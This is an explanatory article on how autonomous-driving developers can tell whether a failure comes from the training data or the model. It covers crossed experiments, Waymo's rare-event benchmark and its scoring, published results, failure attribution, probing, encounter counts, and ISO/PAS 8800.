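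Developers need to check remote assistants' messages before training on them. If Waymo had used the remote assistant's answer of January 12 as a label, it would have trained the network not to stop for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms.

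## How to test whether data or the model is at fault

Outsiders can't tell which of Waymo's repairs worked, but a company can investigate its own failures because it has the recordings and can retrain its networks. To separate the effect of the data from that of the model, it would train both the old and the new network on the old data, train both again from scratch on the new data, and compare the four results. It would also have to test in conditions that the training data did not cover, find out which part of the system failed, and run enough encounters for a rare failure to appear.

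### The crossed experiment

Suppose a company changes both its training data and its network, and its cars then complete 90% of a set of difficult test routes, up from 60%. The table shows invented percentages of routes completed for the four combinations of old and new data with the old and new network.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | 64 |
| New data | 70 | 90 |

The total gain is 30 points. If the company counts the data change first, it credits 10 points to the data (60 to 70) and 20 to the model (70 to 90). If it counts the model change first, it credits 4 points to the model (60 to 64) and 26 to the data (64 to 90). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the changes interact, and together add 16 points more than the sum of their separate effects, 10 and 4.

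Averaging over the two orders gives the data 18 points and the model 12. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each change gets its separate effect plus half of the 16-point interaction, so the shares add up to 30 and do not depend on the order. However, splitting the interaction equally is only a convention, and no measurement could show that half of it belongs to the data. It is better to report all four scores, because a company that can afford only one of the changes needs the scores for each change alone, 70 and 64, which the average does not show.

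Whether two changes interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or ratios. Suppose either change alone cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%. Whichever change comes first removes 20 percentage points and the second removes only 10, so the changes interact on that scale. But each change halves the failure rate regardless of order, so there is no interaction in ratios.

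Interactions are harder to measure than the averaged shares. If scores vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) between training runs, and the company trains each combination three times, each averaged share has a standard error of about 1.7 points and the interaction has one of about 3.5. An interaction of 16 points would stand out clearly, but one of 5 could easily be noise. The experiment takes 12 training runs. Each combination should be tuned with equal effort, since settings chosen for the old network can put the new one at a disadvantage. The LEAD study left out one of the four combinations, so how much its demonstrations and its network each contributed remains uncertain.

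Testing with on-policy data takes an extra step because each network drives into different situations. The company can let each network collect a dataset, freeze both datasets, and train both networks on each. If the failure persists in all four combinations, the cause may be a driving rule, a missing sensor or the operating domain, but it may also be that neither the new data nor the new network was good enough.

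### What the test set must hold out

A random split of video frames is a poor test because it puts nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. The company has to hold out whole conditions for testing instead.

| Held out | What stays out of training | How it can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Every drive in certain cities or buildings | Another drive down the same street |
| Weather | Every recording made in snow, for example | Artificial snow from augmentation |
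| Robots | Every recording from one type of robot | Adjustments made on that robot before the test |
| Event types | Every example of, say, an animal on the road | A pretrained encoder that learned from such images |

The choice of test conditions affects whether the data change or the model change looks better. If the new data include snow and the test takes place in snow, the data change will probably win. This is a fair result for a company that wants to drive in snow, but it doesn't show whether either change helps in conditions missing from both the old and new datasets. A comparison that covers both cases needs one test set with the newly recorded conditions in unfamiliar places and another with the missing conditions.

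An average over all test drives can hide a rare failure. If 10 of 10,000 drives involve a stopped school bus, a car that passes every bus illegally and makes no other mistake still scores 99.9%. Fixing this fault would add only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. Developers therefore need a separate score for each type of event, with enough examples of each to make the score reliable.

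### Waymo's benchmark for rare events

The Waymo end-to-end benchmark, on which Nguyen and colleagues tested a relative of TFv6, has several of these features. Its dataset, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*, contains 4,021 segments of rare and difficult situations, each 20 seconds long. They give the total as about 12 hours, but the segment lengths add up to about 22 hours. The dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, and some cities appear only in the test set.

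To find the segments, Waymo's software searched 6.39 million miles of driving for certain kinds of event, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. It selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or 0.03% of the total. The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, which is probably an error.

A competing system gets images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. It then plans the next five seconds. Human raters have already graded three possible paths for the same moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters can deduct more for combined faults. The system's score for matching a rated path is

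score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where s is the path's rating and d measures how far the plan is from it. At five seconds, the plan may be up to 7.2 meters ahead of or behind the rated path and up to 1.8 meters to the side. At three seconds, the limits are 4 meters and 1 meter, and all four shrink by up to half at low speeds. The software divides each distance by its limit, and d is the larger result. It uses the best match among the three paths, averages the scores for three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

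A plan within the limits of a path rated 10 gets the full 10 points. A plan 20% beyond the limits gets 6.3, and one 40% or more beyond them gets the minimum score. A harmless but unusual plan can therefore get the same score as one that would hit someone. The limits are generous in the direction of travel because distance is hard to judge from camera images. A car that starts at 11 meters per second or faster can stop 7 meters too late and still get full marks.

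The final score is averaged over 11 scenario types so that the common types don't dominate it. One type, Spotlight, contains especially challenging scenes that Waymo selected by hand. The smaller version of the model in *DriveMA* (2026) scores 8.060 overall but 7.251 on Spotlight. Models can also rank differently on Spotlight than they do overall. In the same comparison, DiffusionLTF scores higher than Swin-Trajectory overall (7.717 to 7.543) but lower on Spotlight (6.414 to 6.670).

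### Current results and what they measure

Waymo held no formal challenges in 2026 but kept its leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. These are some of the test scores published as of November 2026.

| System | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance | 8.135 | Reasoning model, with a controller that sets how strongly the explanation steers the path |
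| GGDriver | 8.110 | Imitation learning, no language model |
| DriveMA, larger version | 8.079 | Vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning |
| RAP | 8.043 | Imitation learning, two networks combined |
| Poutine | 7.986 | Vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning |

The best systems now score about as high as the reference driver in the LEAD study, at 8.10. This does not show that they drive as well as a person, because the test is open-loop and the score may no longer distinguish between good plans.

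The top entry also shows why a hidden test set is useful. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), it scored 8.303 on 358 validation scenes that its developers had kept out of the controller's training. On Waymo's hidden test, it scored 0.17 points lower, a drop three times as large as its lead over DriveMA. The developers had used the validation scenes to pick the best of four versions of the controller, but all four scored between 8.278 and 8.303, so this choice explains little of the drop. The unfamiliar cities may explain more, or the test scenes may be harder.

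The effects of data and model can't be separated using the leaderboard because the entries differ in both. Xu and colleagues observe that training data from other sources clearly helped systems based on language models but brought only minor gains for diffusion planners. That would mean the benefit of extra data depends on the type of model, and they suggest that written reasoning helps a network use unfamiliar data. But their own examples don't fit this well. HMVLM, a language-model system trained only on Waymo's dataset, scored 7.736, while AutoVLA, which trained on two further datasets, scored 7.556. Poutine used extra data and did better than both, but its reinforcement learning also used the benchmark's own score as a reward.

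Xu and colleagues also made three changes to one model in turn and tested it on an internal set of rare scenes. Training on the new dataset raised the score from 7.14 to 7.22, using several cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39. The series covers only one of six possible orders and four of the eight combinations, so the similar gains do not establish that the three changes are equally valuable. The series is sufficient for its purpose, which was to check that the score rises when a model should improve.

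*GGDriver* (2026) contains a better-controlled model-centric comparison. The planner proposes 64 paths and then processes the parts of the image that each path crosses a second time. With the data and architecture fixed, it scored 8.07 on the validation set when this second step used the parts along each path, 7.98 when it used the whole image, and 7.71 when it used the same number of random parts. These differences are larger than most gaps at the top of the leaderboard, although each comes from a single training run. The team would need to repeat the comparison with a second training set to find out whether more data would reduce the benefit.

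Researchers disagree about how well the score reflects safety. In the supplement to the 2026 version of *WOD-E2E*, Waymo reports a simulation in which its car followed the rated paths and other road users reacted to it. The raters' favorite path was also the best by closed-loop measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path chosen by its distance from a reference path. This supports the raters' judgment but hardly tests the formula for scoring plans that fall between the rated paths.

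In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether a plan added a threat that the recorded driver's path did not have. In 151 validation scenes, they found added threats in 65% of the plans from their own version of Poutine and 51% of those from RAP. Even among the plans with the highest Waymo scores, 40% had one. Threats included poor driving quality as well as likely collisions, and only 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's had a threat in the collision category.

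Sun and colleagues argue that their measure is also better at finding scenes that are hard for every planner. The scenes it flagged for Poutine and for RAP overlapped by 73%, while the two planners' worst tenths of scenes by Waymo's score overlapped by 25%. This comparison is unfair because their measure flags more than half of all scenes. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 40%, and two random tenths by about 5%. Compared with chance, Waymo's score does reasonably well at finding scenes that are hard for both planners.

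### Finding the faulty part

Developers can't tell from any of these scores where in a system a failure began. For a modular system, they can go through the failed runs and count the causes. Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* for ReasonNav, a robot that looks for a given room in an unfamiliar building by reading signs and asking people for directions. A vision-language model decides where to go next, and separate modules detect signs, doors and people, build the map and plan the path. The robot found the room in seven of 12 trials in real buildings and eight of 14 in a simulated hospital. For each failure, the researchers listed up to three causes.

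| Cause | Real buildings | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | 33% | 21% |
| Missed detection | 27% | 21% |
| Faulty reasoning | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong directions from a person | 13% | 0% |
| Localization and mapping | 7% | 14% |
| Path planning or control | 0% | 29% |

Detection was the main problem in the real buildings, where the robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels. Chandaka and colleagues name path planning as the main problem in simulation, because the planner had difficulty with the hospital's narrow corridors. Path planning is the largest single row, but the two detection rows add up to 43%, so detection was the bigger problem in simulation too. A team that tested only in simulation might still have spent its time on the planner, which caused none of the failures in the real buildings.

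The table covers only 11 failures, five real and six simulated, and the simulated column adds up to 93%. It also shows how often each cause contributed to a failure, not how many runs would have succeeded without it. To measure that, the researchers could replace one module's output with the correct answer and repeat the run, which is fairly easy in simulation. If the robot succeeds with perfect detections, detection is worth improving. They could then run the crossed experiment on the detector alone, using old and new images of posters and two detector designs, which is much less work than retraining everything.

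Published results rarely contain enough information for this kind of analysis. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, propose a standard report card for large models that developers move from one robot to another. It has 11 items, including which parts of the model changed, how much data came from the new robot, how often people intervened and why runs failed. It also separates trials used to adjust the robot from trials used to measure it. Failures fall into four groups:

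- **Meaning and perception.** The system misunderstands the instruction or misidentifies an object.
- **Data and interfaces.** The model's commands don't match the format or timing that the new robot expects.
- **Differences between bodies.** The new robot can't reach a position that the original one could.
- **Execution.** The robot slips, makes unsafe contact or can't resume after stopping.

When Domae and colleagues applied the card to nine groups of published methods, they found no counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries for seven of the groups. A high success rate in those papers could partly reflect people stepping in.

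The scheme is for robot arms and hands, so a version for driving would need other groups, such as prediction and right of way. Assigning causes also takes judgment. In a related exercise, three researchers independently decided at which stage the main work remained for each of 21 groups of methods, and all three agreed on only 10. Even agreeing on a cause doesn't establish whether the data or the model is at fault, since either could lead a network to misidentify an object.

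### Looking inside an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network may have no separate modules to replace, but researchers can use probes instead. Jeon and colleagues, for example, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of driving policies. They found that the danger signal in the imitation policy came too late, becoming clear only in the last second before a collision.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Jeon and colleagues altered the network's internal state for one vehicle so that the probe placed it somewhere else, such as in the car's path. They then used a second set of probes to check whether the car's planned path had changed too. It changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART, a model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

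The most useful cases for finding a fault are those in which the researchers corrected a wrong prediction. The plan improved in 20 of 34 such cases, so prediction errors seem to cause some bad plans. In the other 14, correcting the prediction did not improve the plan.

These experiments have several limits. The probes divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 meters wide, several times the width of a lane. The researchers measured the planned path from the internal state but did not let the car drive it. They also show only a few random changes for comparison, so it is unclear how often a random change would also have altered the plan.

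Probing can locate a fault in prediction, but it can't show whether the data or the network caused it. A crossed experiment could help here too, scored by when the danger signal appears. If adding near-collisions to the training data makes the signal appear earlier in the same network, the old data were at least part of the problem.

### How many clean encounters are enough

After a repair, a company wants to show that the failure has become rare. Suppose each encounter with a school bus has the same probability p of a violation and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

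(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 encounters without a violation. With one violation, it needs about 47,000 encounters in total, and with two, about 63,000.

A fleet that meets 3,000 school buses a week, which would fit Waymo's mention of thousands, could reach 30,000 in ten weeks of term. But someone has to check every encounter, since a violation that nobody notices would count as a success. Thirty thousand video frames from 100 encounters count as only 100 encounters. The encounters must also be varied, because repeated passes of the same bus stop on quiet mornings are weak evidence of how the cars behave on a busy road in the rain. If the company changes the relevant software, the count starts again, unless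 it can show that the change has no effect on this behavior.

The same rule limits what benchmarks can show. A system that planned all 1,505 of Waymo's test scenes without a serious error could still fail in as many as 1 in 500 such scenes. Each scenario type has only about 137 scenes on average, so a system with no serious errors on one type could still fail in as many as 1 in 46 scenes of that type.

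Comparing two versions takes far more encounters than checking one. If the old version fails once in 10,000 encounters and the new one half as often, each needs about 450,000 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A crossed experiment with four combinations would need 1.8 million in total. No company could responsibly collect these on public roads with versions it expects to fail, so experiments on rare failures have to use simulation or a test set with many of the difficult events. Road driving can then check the version the company chooses.

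### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO's international specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds and covers inadequate outputs from AI components, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough.

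ISO's August 2024 draft of the specification covers both data and models, with one clause on data and another on the choice of AI technology and architectural measures. A summary of an earlier ISO draft mentions the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures to control failures, and the evidence that a safety argument needs. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers should derive requirements from several sources, including the range of inputs the system may receive and weaknesses that appear in operation. A failure on the road should therefore lead to a new requirement.

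Companies still have to turn this into measurable targets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* proposes such targets for datasets and a way to trace each one back to a safety requirement. A target might set how much driving a dataset must contain from each country, in each kind of weather and at night. Meeting it would show that the data are broad, but not that a particular network has learned enough from them.

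ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates that engineers can test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no such translation exists for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person takes over on request. Before a company can calculate how many error-free encounters it needs, it has to decide, for example, whether illegally passing one school bus in 10,000 is acceptable.
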